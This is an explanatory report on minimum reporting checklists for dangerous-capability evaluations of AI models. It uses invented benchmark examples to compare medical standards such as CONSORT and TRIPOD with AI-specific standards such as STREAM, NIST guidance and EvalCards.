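# Minimum reporting checklists for dangerous-capability evaluations, modelled on CONSORT and TRIPOD

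## What a reporting checklist does for capability scores

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or carrying out AI research on its own. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and often while they are still training it. They publish the results in a model report, which some call a system card or model card. A reporting checklist lists the details that should accompany each result, such as how many tasks the model faced, which version they tested and how many tries it had. Medicine already has such checklists, including CONSORT for randomised trials and TRIPOD for prediction models.

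### Who publishes the scores, and what rests on them

Both developers and government institutes publish results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, has reported how Anthropic's Mythos Preview did on "capture the flag" challenges, where a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden string, and on longer simulated attacks.

A developer's own test results directly affect its decisions about a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI commits to safeguards even during development. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's model Astra was the first to reach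 Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also planned to restrict the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers.

The thresholds may change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported the company's statement that it was rewriting the framework. If anything, decisions now depend more closely on tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass at each step from research to internal use to public release.

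People outside the companies also depend on these results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, argues that governments and independent experts need the evidence to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough.

### The parts of a test

Many published scores come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks (questions or problems) with a rule for marking them. Cybench, a public benchmark for hacking skills, has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions.

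The harness is the software that presents the tasks to the model, runs its answers and records the scores. A model that must act over many steps also needs a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control loop that let it run a command, read the output and choose the next command. Developers use different terms for these. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the harness an "evaluation harness" and the scaffold an "agent harness", so "harness" alone in a model report can mean either. Anthropic also points out that a test of an agent measures the model and its scaffold together.

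An attempt is one try by the model at one task. The budget is the limit on tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time, steps or money for that attempt. The model variant is the exact version tested, including which saved checkpoint from training was used and whether safeguards were on. Elicitation is everything testers do to bring out a model's best performance, including prompting, scaffolds, extra training and repeated attempts. A capable model can score low if elicitation is poor. A baseline is the performance of people or another system, used to judge the model's score.

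Two announcements about ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, differ in how much testing detail accompanies the score. Anthropic ran its Claude models on an identical harness with a budget of 300 turns and three attempts. It ran two versions of the test, one with added reminders about the budget, then gave the results and full transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who verified them. OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100%. The sentence reporting that score doesn't give the budget or the number of attempts, but OpenAI promised fuller details of its testing in the system card at launch.

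### Developers A and B

Suppose two developers test their models on the same 40-task benchmark of hacking skills. Both developers and all their numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 40 | 40 |
| Tasks run | 40 | 35 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 10 |
| A task counts as solved if | the single attempt succeeds | any of the ten attempts succeeds |
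| Tasks solved | 28 | 28 |
| Published score | 70% | 80% |

Both models solved 28 tasks. B's model scores ten points higher only because its total was divided by 35 instead of 40, so a reader who sees only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that it is better at hacking.

If A's model failed all five missing tasks, A's score on the remaining 35 is 28/35, or 80%, the same as B's. If it solved all five, A's score on those 35 drops to 23/35, about 66%. B's score on the full benchmark could be anywhere from 28/40 (70%) to 33/40 (about 83%).

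The ten attempts matter more because B's measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which rises with *k*. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* were the same for every task, B's 80% over ten attempts would imply a *p* of only about 15%, since 1 − 0.85^10 is roughly 0.80. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the possible range is wider. B's model could have succeeded on between one and ten attempts at each of the 28 tasks it solved, so its success rate per attempt could be from 8% (28 of 350) to 80% (280 of 350).

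So readers can't tell from the published figures of 70% and 80% which model is more capable. On the shared tasks, A's model might solve 80% at the first try and B's 8%, or A's might solve 66% and B's 80%.

Both of B's choices are realistic. According to one reader's notes on an Anthropic system card, headed *Cybench*, Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks because of infrastructure constraints, with ten attempts per task for Mythos Preview and 30 for some earlier models. Unlike B, Anthropic reported the success rate of a single attempt. "Ten attempts per task" could describe either calculation, so the reader needs to know which one the developer used.

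### Good tests, complete reports, comparable scores and sound judgements

People who call capability scores unreliable may be objecting to the quality of the test, the completeness of the report, the comparability of the results or the judgement of risk that someone draws from them. In practice, one of these can be good while another is poor. A checklist directly affects only completeness, which is the share of applicable checklist items that a report supplies.

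Test quality is whether the test measures what it should. OpenAI worried that ExploitBench was contaminated, meaning that its answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new internal benchmark from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Reporting every setting in the original run would not have removed that worry.

An older case also shows that disclosing a test's format can help outsiders interpret the scores without making the test more discriminating. The Virology Capabilities Test asks models to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's report on its o3 model disclosed that it had used a format with one correct choice per question, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, contrast this with a later run by SecureBio, the test's designer.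 SecureBio required models to pick out all the correct choices, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Because OpenAI had disclosed its format, outsiders could identify a likely reason for the tie: the easier format had hit its ceiling.

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a model report can satisfy their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. They warn against using compliance to judge whether a model is safe.

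Two scores are comparable when a difference between them can be attributed to the models and not to how the developers tested them. Two developers could fill in every line of a checklist and still report incomparable scores, though the completed checklists would make this obvious. Comparability does not always require identical conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies, recommends the same scoring rules for every model. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. In that case the quality of the elicitation has to match, and this is much harder to record on a form than the number of attempts.

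A company can have accurate, comparable scores and still misjudge the risk. Whether 70% on a set of hacking tasks is dangerous depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, how well defended the likely targets are and what attackers can already do without it. OpenAI based its designation of Astra as Critical on both benchmarks and expert-led assessments, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

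A checklist may improve testing and judgement indirectly. McCaslin and colleagues hope that detailed reports will allow peer review and let developers learn from one another's methods. Any such improvement depends on somebody reading the details and on developers responding to criticism.

### What readers can do with the details

The simplest use of disclosed details is to decide whether two scores can be compared. A used 40 tasks and one attempt, while B used 35 tasks and ten attempts, so their scores are not directly comparable. Even if the set-ups matched, the scores could differ by chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of one model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another that answers 87. The 95% confidence interval around the 83 runs from 74% to 89%, so the reader may have no statistical reason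 to rank one model above the other.

Adjusting one score to match the other requires more detailed reporting. Suppose B publishes the number of successful attempts for each task, and its model solved 14 tasks in all ten attempts and another 14 in only two of the ten. That makes 168 successes in 350 attempts, a single-attempt rate of 48%. Suppose A also publishes its result for each task, and its model solved two of the five tasks that B left out. A's score on the 35 shared tasks is then 26/35, or 74%. This reverses the order of the two scores without either developer rerunning its evaluation.

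The adjustment works in only one direction, because nobody can calculate A's ten-attempt score from one attempt per task. Readers can't adjust for some differences at all. If B used a better scaffold, for example, a reader who knows this can compare the scores more cautiously but can't calculate how much the scaffold added to B's score.

Repeating the test is the most demanding use of a report. An outsider needs the tasks, the harness, the scaffold, the prompts and access to the same model variant. McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a highly detailed report may not make this possible, since developers often test private model versions with private scaffolds on private benchmarks. Some of this secrecy is justified. ISED advises evaluators to withhold questions that contain instructions for weapons, and to keep part of any test set private so that it stays out of later models' training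 data. A third party with confidential access can partly make up for what outsiders can't see. The ExploitBench team, for instance, could check Anthropic's results from the transcripts.

A minimum checklist can reasonably aim to let readers judge whether capability scores are comparable, and can make some adjustments possible. It is worth having even if it doesn't give readers enough information to replicate the evaluations.

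### Why developers leave details out

A developer that tests its own model may benefit from either a low score or a high one. A low score on a dangerous capability helps keep the model below a threshold, avoiding new safeguards and a delayed release, while a high score advertises a powerful product. Testing only with safeguards switched on lowers the score, and allowing extra attempts or leaving out hard tasks raises it. These choices help the developer only if readers do not know about them.

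McCaslin and colleagues cite work on developers who report results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone got around them. In ordinary capability testing, they add, companies have tried several model variants to score well on particular benchmarks and have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They also cite cases from other industries, including Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests and Merck's obscuring of worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These examples show that companies have a motive to mislead and sometimes act on it, but not that any AI developer has left details out of a dangerous-capability result in order to mislead.

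Time pressure alone can produce the same gaps. Developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with contributions from several internal teams and outside evaluators. The engineer who knows why five tasks never ran may not be the person who writes up the benchmark.

Other omissions look like habit. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which the American standards agency released in January 2026, describes consistent practices for transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Reed and colleagues compared how three model reports from spring 2025 presented results on versions of the virology test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals, so each company left out something that a competitor published.

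Even here, intent is hard to rule out, though the omission alone doesn't prove it. Reed and colleagues compared the scores of Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those of human experts, and the model outscored the experts on three of six tests. The missing baseline therefore made the model look less impressive and less dangerous.

A checklist reminds a hurried team to report the five missing tasks. A developer that would prefer not to mention them must leave a visible blank, give a reason or make a false statement. The checklist doesn't protect against false statements unless someone checks the entries.

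## How CONSORT and TRIPOD work

In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients receive a treatment and which receive a placebo or another treatment. Chance makes the groups similar on average, so if they later differ by more than luck would explain, the treatment is probably the cause. Readers can rely on this reasoning only if they know how the researchers assigned patients, who dropped out and what the researchers measured. Many trial reports in the early 1990s left out this information, which led to the creation of CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials).

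### From SORT to CONSORT 2025

Methodologists had documented omissions in trial reports for years. According to Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, the matter became urgent as evidence grew that some poorly conducted or poorly reported parts of trials were associated with biased results. In 1994, two initiatives, SORT (Standardised Reporting of Trials) and Asilomar, produced proposals that led David Moher and Drummond Rennie to organise the first CONSORT statement. SORT had tried a rigid format for trial reports, which failed in a pilot with an editor and authors. CONSORT therefore lets authors put the required details anywhere in the article.

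*Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in patients with HIV* dates the first version of CONSORT to August 1996 and its revisions to April 2001 and March 2010. The 2010 version had 25 items. It added one on changes to a trial's outcomes, because studies had found that researchers often published results for outcomes they had not planned to measure and left out the ones they had. It also split several items in two. Many journals expect authors to write a page number beside each item, and an author who had described which patients could join, but not where the trial took place, could still enter a page number for an item covering both. Similarly, if a capability checklist had a single item for "model and settings", an author could enter a page number after describing only one of them.

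The current version of CONSORT dates from April 2025 and has 30 items. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists seven additions, three revisions and one deletion. The new items include how researchers handled missing data and how staff actually delivered the treatment. A new section on open science brings together registration, access to the protocol and analysis plan, data sharing, funding and conflicts of interest. The paper opens by quoting the statistician Douglas Altman, who wrote in 1996 that readers should not have to "infer what was probably done".

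### TRIPOD and its AI versions

TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis) covers studies of clinical prediction models. These models use several facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the probability that the patient has or will develop a disease. Some studies build a new model, and others check how well an existing one predicts for new patients. The second kind is much like a capability test, since researchers measure how well a model performs, usually without randomised groups.

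TRIPOD appeared in January 2015 in more than ten medical journals. It has 22 main items, or 37 when their parts are counted separately. Of these, 25 apply to every study, six only to building a model and six only to checking one. *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies* (Heus, Damen and colleagues, 2018) examined 146 papers from just before the launch. The full model specification, meaning everything needed to calculate a new patient's risk, was reported for only 17% of the models to which that item applied. The papers often omitted the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk.

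If a paper reports every coefficient in a risk model except the intercept, a doctor can't use the model to calculate a patient's risk. In an invented model, a patient's characteristics add up to 1.5, and the risk is 1/(1 + e^−(*a* + 1.5)), where *a* is the intercept. The patient's risk is 18% if *a* is −3 and 62% if *a* is −1.

TRIPOD 2015 was written mainly for regression, in which the finished model is an equation that fits on a page. Most machine-learning models can't be written out this way. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaces the 2015 version and covers both approaches, with 27 main items and 52 subitems. It also adds items on fairness, open science and patient involvement.

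Language models raised further problems. A radiology study, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, points out that a model can give different answers to the same input because it generates text by random sampling. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) addresses such problems with 19 main items and 50 subitems, including the model's version, the prompts and the computing power used. Fourteen main items and 32 subitems apply to all studies. Whether the rest apply depends on the type of study and the model's task, such as summarising a record or answering a question.

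### How guideline groups choose items

The CONSORT group starts from research on reporting and bias, and by 2010 its database held more than 700 studies. Schulz and colleagues say they kept only items "absolutely fundamental" to reporting a trial. They left out ethics committee approval, although it is important, because funders strictly enforce it and journals usually cover it in their own instructions. They left out on-site monitoring because they had neither evidence nor agreement that reporting it was valuable. They also dropped an existing request to say whether blinding had worked, because no evidence supported the methods for checking it.

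Guideline groups then usually run a Delphi survey, in which a large panel rates each proposed item over several rounds, and hold a smaller meeting to decide on the remaining items. The CONSORT 2025 survey had 317 participants in the first of its three rounds and 290 in the last. Statisticians, epidemiologists and other methodologists made up the largest group, but the panel also included 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. Thirty invited experts discussed the results over two days in March 2023. They used polls to gauge opinion but set no formal threshold for agreement, and the executive group settled the wording afterwards.

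Collins and colleagues started with 65 candidate items and carried an item forward if at least 70% of respondents rated it desirable or essential. In the second round, which had 200 respondents, patient and public involvement reached 69%, but the steering group kept it for discussion and it became item 19. Even a numerical rule leaves the organisers some discretion, which would matter more if the organisers were companies choosing what they had to disclose.

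These panels included both people who write reports and people who use them. A panel for capability tests would likewise need engineers who know which settings affect a score, as well as the outside evaluators and officials who have to interpret it.

### The checklist and the documents around it

The checklist is short, often with a single sentence per item. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that authors submit a completed copy with the manuscript, showing where the article covers each item. Their separate guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025), gives each item a published example of good reporting, a rationale and references to the evidence. The first item, for instance, is to identify the study as a randomised trial in its title. The example is the title of a real trial, and the rationale is that database indexers may otherwise misclassify the study, so that people searching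 for trials don't find it.

CONSORT also includes a flow diagram, which follows participants through enrolment, assignment to a group, follow-up and analysis. If 200 patients enter a trial and 170 appear in the final analysis, the diagram shows at which stages the other 30 dropped out or were left out. The same layout would work for the tasks and attempts in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

CONSORT has extensions for particular trial designs and topics. The one for cluster trials, which randomise whole groups such as villages or clinics, covers details that don't arise when researchers randomise individuals. Others cover crossover trials, harms and abstracts. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 11 items for trials of treatments that involve AI, according to *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*. A systematic review, *Mapping and Quality Appraisal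 of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*, found 27 AI-specific guidelines and checklists for health research from 2020 to 2025. TRIPOD-LLM, by Gallifant and colleagues, handles different kinds of study more neatly. Authors enter their study type and task on a website, which then shows only the items that apply. Multiple-choice tests and agent tests could share a capability checklist in the same way.

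None of these guidelines sets rules for running a study. Schulz and colleagues warn against adding up a trial's completed items into a "quality score". They also acknowledge that some authors might report what the checklist suggests they should have done instead of what they did. They recommend that reviewers and editors compare the article with the trial's protocol, its public registration and regulators' records. Outsiders often have no such documents for checking a capability result.

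### Items with counterparts in capability testing

The medical items are easier to adapt if we think of tasks as the patients and the model, with its scaffold and settings, as the treatment. The last column of the table shows which guideline's wording is the better starting point.

| Item | What medical authors report | Counterpart in a capability test | Closer guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
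| Eligibility | Who could take part | Which tasks qualified, and the rule for leaving any out | CONSORT |
| Intervention | The treatment in enough detail to repeat it, and how staff actually delivered it | Prompts, scaffold, settings and budget, as planned and as used | TRIPOD-LLM for prompts and settings; CONSORT for planned against actual |
| Outcomes | What the researchers decided in advance to measure, how and when | What counts as solving a task, and how attempts combine into a score | CONSORT |
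| Later changes | Changes after the trial began, with reasons | Changes to tasks, scoring or scaffold after testing began, with reasons | CONSORT |
| Sample size | How many patients, and why | How many tasks and attempts, and why that is enough | TRIPOD+AI |
| Blinding | Who didn't know which treatment a patient received | Whether graders knew which model or person wrote an answer | TRIPOD+AI |
| Losses and exclusions | Patients who left the trial or the analysis, with reasons | Tasks never run and attempts that crashed or that testers discarded, with reasons | CONSORT |
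| Effect size | The difference between groups, with its interval | The gap between a model and a baseline, with its interval | CONSORT |
| Registration and protocol | Where readers can find the dated plan | A dated test plan, including any threshold for action | CONSORT |
| Model specification | Everything needed to run the prediction model | The exact model variant, and how outsiders can use it | TRIPOD+AI for access; TRIPOD-LLM for name and version |
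| Performance measures | Every measure used, with intervals | Every score calculated, with intervals | TRIPOD+AI |

**Eligibility and exclusions.** CONSORT separates the rules for entering a trial from losses after randomisation. In the invented example, Developer B left out five of 40 tasks. If B excluded them before testing because its computers couldn't run them, the exclusion is an eligibility rule, and the remaining 35 tasks may still give a fair score for a narrower test. If B dropped them after its model had failed them, the score is biased upwards. B would report 35 tasks in either case, so the reader also needs to know why and when the other five were excluded.

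CONSORT 2025 breaks an outcome into four parts: the variable, how researchers analyse it, how they combine patients' results, and the time point. A trial might measure blood pressure, analysed as the change from the start, averaged across patients, at 12 weeks. A hacking test might record whether the model retrieved the hidden string, scored yes or no for each attempt, with a task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, within a fixed token budget. Two developers could both call their measure "tasks solved" even if one used a single attempt per task and the other took the best of ten. The difference would show up only in the third part.

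**The intervention.** CONSORT covers both the planned treatment and what patients actually received, since patients may skip doses. In a capability test, a stated budget of a million tokens per attempt is similarly misleading if a server fault cut most attempts short. TRIPOD-LLM is the better guide to reporting the set-up. Its items cover how researchers designed and selected prompts, settings such as temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) and maximum length, and the date of testing for closed models. Gallifant and colleagues wrote it with text-only models in healthcare in mind, and it has no specific item for the number of attempts per task, the tools in an agent's scaffold or whether safeguards were on. A checklist for capability tests would have to add these.

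**Sample size and blinding.** Trial researchers calculate in advance how many patients they need to detect a difference between groups. Testers who use an existing benchmark inherit its size, so the TRIPOD+AI item fits them better, because under it authors justify that the study was large enough to answer their question. A trial may blind patients, doctors and assessors to who received which treatment, whereas in a capability test the concern is mainly the graders. Heus and colleagues treated blinding as a non-issue when the outcome was death from any cause, which requires no judgement from the assessor. Checking a retrieved string requires none either, but grading a written plan for a laboratory procedure does, and for such grading TRIPOD-LLM adds the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed with one another.

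**Effect size and performance.** For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT calls for both absolute and relative effect sizes. A treatment that cuts deaths from 2% to 1% halves the risk and saves one patient in 100. Likewise, a model whose success rate on a dangerous task rises from 1% to 2% has doubled its score but still fails 98 times in 100. TRIPOD+AI calls for reporting all performance measures, with confidence intervals, which guards against showing only the flattering ones. Before TRIPOD, 79% of prediction models had a reported measure of discrimination (how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't), but only 29% had one of calibration (whether the predicted risks match what happens). A developer that publishes a ten-attempt score without the single-attempt score leaves a similar gap. TRIPOD-LLM's item on performance doesn't mention intervals, so a capability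 checklist should take that requirement from the older guidelines.

**Registration and specification.** A registered trial has a public, dated record that lets readers see whether its aims changed. The CONSORT group added access to the protocol in 2010 after evidence that authors often did not follow their own. A developer could likewise register a test plan, lodging it confidentially with an outside body if the details were hazardous. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors can specify a model by pointing to a programming interface through which others can run it and stating any restrictions on access, so a company could meet that item while keeping its model's weights secret. TRIPOD-LLM also lets researchers who study someone else's model state that a detail is unavailable from its developer, but a developer testing its own model could hardly give that reason.

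### Where the analogy fails

A trial estimates an effect by comparing randomised groups. If a clinic's blood-pressure monitors all read five points too high, the error appears in both groups and cancels out when the researchers subtract one average from the other. Most capability scores have no comparison group, so a clumsy scaffold or a tight budget lowers the score directly, and readers cannot tell from the result that this has happened. Describing the set-up is therefore even more important than in a trial.

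Uplift studies are the exception. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task, such as a laboratory procedure, with or without a model's help. These studies are randomised trials, so CONSORT applies to them with few changes.

The two kinds of study also have different aims. Trial researchers want an unbiased estimate of a treatment's effect, while capability testers often want an upper bound on what a model could do in the hands of a skilled and persistent attacker. No test can establish this bound conclusively, because better elicitation might still raise the score.

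This changes the purpose of the items on planning and later changes. Suppose testers try a model with three scaffolds and it scores 40%, 55% and 70%. In a trial, CONSORT's item on changes was meant to expose researchers who measure three outcomes and publish the best. For a decision about danger, 70% is the most relevant score, because an attacker could use the best scaffold too. Testers who see a model fail for a silly reason should fix the prompt and try again, even if their plan didn't mention it. A capability checklist shouldn't discourage this, but it should have testers report how many set-ups they tried, how they chose among them and what each one scored, so that readers don't compare the best of three scores with a rival's only score.

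A doctor can use a trial's eligibility criteria to judge which patients its result may apply to. But testers rarely draw benchmark tasks from such a clearly defined population, so even with a full account of how the tasks were selected, readers can't work out what share of real attacks the model could carry out.

CONSORT and TRIPOD are also updated slowly compared with AI. CONSORT's revisions came roughly five, nine and 15 years apart, and TRIPOD+AI took five years from announcement to publication, while AI models and benchmarks change within months. Even the model behind a single product name may change, which is why Gallifant and colleagues want studies to record whether the model was frozen or could change during data collection.

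TRIPOD-LLM was developed faster, with a single survey round in which 26 of the 56 people invited took part, and was published ten months after the survey opened. Its developers concede that the quick procedure may have limited the breadth of input. To compensate, they made the guideline a living document. An expert panel meets every three months and can change, merge, split or retire items, and authors cite the version they used.

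Frequent revision makes reports harder to compare over time. If this year's version adds an item on failed attempts, last year's reports may omit them. Developers of a capability checklist would do better to keep the core items stable, such as the tasks run, the attempts made and the results excluded, and to revise the items on scaffolds and settings as the technology changes.

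## Existing reporting standards for AI evaluations

Machine-learning researchers had reporting guidelines before any existed for dangerous-capability evaluations. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, a standard format for developers to describe a model and its test results, and the NeurIPS conference introduced a reproducibility checklist for research papers. The closest counterpart to CONSORT for dangerous-capability evaluations is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025.

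### How STREAM works

STREAM has 28 checklist items in six groups. It grew out of a checklist that one of its authors, Luca Righetti, had written for analysing reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each expanded that checklist separately, drawing on shortcomings they had noticed in recent model reports, then merged their drafts. Twenty-three outside experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the merged draft. The CONSORT 2025 panel instead rated the proposed items over three rounds, so STREAM depends more on its authors' judgement about what readers need.

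McCaslin and colleagues wanted items that a developer couldn't satisfy with vague answers, so they preferred specific questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, to a general one about how a test was developed. They also wanted to limit the extra work, and when they wrote sample entries, they found that many items took only a few sentences. Their three-page template separates details that apply to all the tests in a model report, such as the model versions, from those specific to one test.

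Each item has a "minimum" level and a "full credit" level. The table gives one item from each group as an example.

| Group | Items | Example: minimum | Example: added for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | One task from the test with a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether that task is typical in difficulty and relevance |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of tasks run | Size of the full test, and how the testers chose the subset |
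| Model elicitation | 3 | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether its safeguards were complete or reduced | If the developer tested only other versions, an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's |
| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or other measure of uncertainty | Number of runs behind the score |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How much time people had for the test, and what resources | How the testers motivated them, and how long a typical task took |
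| Results interpretation | 5 | Some statement of how long the safety team had to consider the results before release | A rough figure for that time |

Some items apply only to certain tests. For example, the three items on human graders do not apply if another model graded the answers. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

A report scores 0.5 on an item if it supplies everything in the minimum, and 1 if it also supplies all or most of the details for full credit. Otherwise it scores 0. Developer B, from the invented example, ran 35 of a benchmark's 40 tasks and published a score of 80%. If B reports only the percentage, it scores 0 on the item for number of tasks. It scores 0.5 if it adds that it ran 35 tasks, and 1 if it also explains that the full benchmark has 40 and that its computers couldn't run the other five. Developer A ran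 all 40 tasks, so it only has to state that number to score 1.

A developer gets half marks only if it reports everything in the minimum. For elicitation, the minimum includes how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and whether it had tools or a scaffold. A developer that published its prompts in full but didn't mention tools would score 0, because details from the higher level can't make up for a gap in the minimum.

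The rule for full credit on elicitation is looser because it requires only "all or most" of the listed details. These include settings such as temperature, the process of designing prompts, any data used for extra training, and limits on tokens or time, which count only at this level. A report could therefore omit the limits and still score 1. Readers need these limits to compare two developers' scores, so a separate item for them would be safer.

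McCaslin and colleagues consider a model report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every item on their checklist. They give half marks to recognise honest but incomplete efforts. To make the grading consistent, they had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version of the checklist, then clarified its wording. They do not penalise a developer for withholding hazardous details if an independent body has seen those details and vouches for them in the report.

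All other information has to appear in the model report itself. If a benchmark's designers published human experts' scores in their own paper, a developer that uses the benchmark gets no credit for that baseline unless its report repeats the scores. This creates some duplication, but readers get the evidence in one place and don't have to work out which of several published baselines the developer meant. Grading is also more manageable, because a grader doesn't have to search a company's blog posts and technical papers before marking an item as missing.

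The items on interpretation go further than anything in CONSORT. A developer states what it concluded about the model's risk, what results would have changed that conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance. It also describes any notable disagreements among its staff and predicts how performance might improve over the next three to six months. If it plans to release the model openly, it also predicts improvement over the next 12 to 24 months. These details help the reader check how the developer got from its scores to its release decision and whether it had time to think about the results, though they don't help the reader compare two scores.

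### The limits of STREAM's scope

Version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues started there because governments have long studied these threats and because developers seem closer to agreement on which capabilities would be dangerous. They expect that extending the standard to hacking or AI research would be relatively straightforward. Several items already require extra details for agents, including the success criteria, available tools and environment.

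Tests of agents may need more than this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left them out of its guidance because they raise further questions about the scaffold, the isolated computer environment and how reliably an agent repeats its performance. Many hacking tests are agent tests, so an extension to hacking would have to cover all three.

STREAM also excludes uplift studies and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for weaknesses. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues point researchers to CONSORT and to SPIRIT, a medical guideline for trial protocols. They also interviewed people who had run such studies and found reporting problems that medical trials don't share. For example, researchers can't let volunteers make a dangerous pathogen, so they substitute a harmless one, which may be easier or harder to produce. A study that lasts a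 few days may miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. Many interviewees thought purely written tasks, such as devising a plan on paper, were a poor substitute for realistic ones.

CONSORT would require researchers to describe the volunteers, the task and the results, but it has no item on how well a harmless task stands in for a dangerous one. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report how they chose the task, why they picked their measurements and whether they consulted specialists.

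### Other standards and their readers

NIST's draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for technical staff who test language models and agents with automated benchmarks. Its three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

The International Network built on the NIST draft to produce guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning testers outside the company that made the model. The guidance covers existing, automatically graded tests, but not how to interpret the results. Much of it is about the records testers should keep, including full logs of each run, the exact version of the test's code and every setting they tried and discarded. These records help outsiders only if the testers publish them or let someone else inspect them. STREAM, by comparison, covers only what a developer puts in its model report.

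Adjusting prompts on the same tasks that produce the final score can inflate that score, so the International Network recommends setting aside separate tasks for the final run, typically 20% to 30% of the benchmark. On a 40-task benchmark, that would leave eight to 12 tasks. A tester who follows this recommendation could therefore publish a score based on far fewer tasks than one who doesn't, and a reader who knew only the benchmark's name could not tell. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and a tester with few tasks might reasonably choose a different split, which is another reason to report the split.

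Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, has reporting guidance for everyone who evaluates AI, including developers, governments and independent researchers. It asks them to report at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest, such as a developer's stake in tests of its own model. ISED also recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for the developer, who may need to know about specific vulnerabilities to fix them.

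*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter summary that developers would display wherever people download or use a model. For each benchmark, the card lists the ability measured, the metric, the zero-shot score (without worked examples in the prompt) and the score with any other prompting method. A separate section covers safety tests. Developers can choose their own benchmarks and report only the ones they have run.

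Dhar and colleagues tried the format by filling in a card for a version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which is unusually open about its work. They still had to check cited papers and benchmark websites to find out which metrics the developers had used. The card listed nine capability benchmarks. Three had zero-shot scores, and for the other six the developers had included three to 15 worked examples in the prompt. The safety result was a single average over six datasets, so a reader couldn't tell whether the model did badly on any one kind of risk. This simple card makes differences in prompting easy to see, but it has no fields for the number of tasks, the budget or the uncertainty of a score.

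A later project with a similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), is instead a website that gathers published scores, matches the different names people use for the same model or benchmark, and flags missing information. It shows what a short claim can leave out. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to an accuracy score that the firm Artificial Analysis published for a version called MATH-500. The website opens with plain sentences for policymakers, such as a note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. Researchers can switch to a view that lists the missing settings.

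The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in 2025, focuses more on the benchmark than on the model. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its reporting requirements include disclosing a benchmark's limitations, how its designers dealt with them and how readers should interpret the results.

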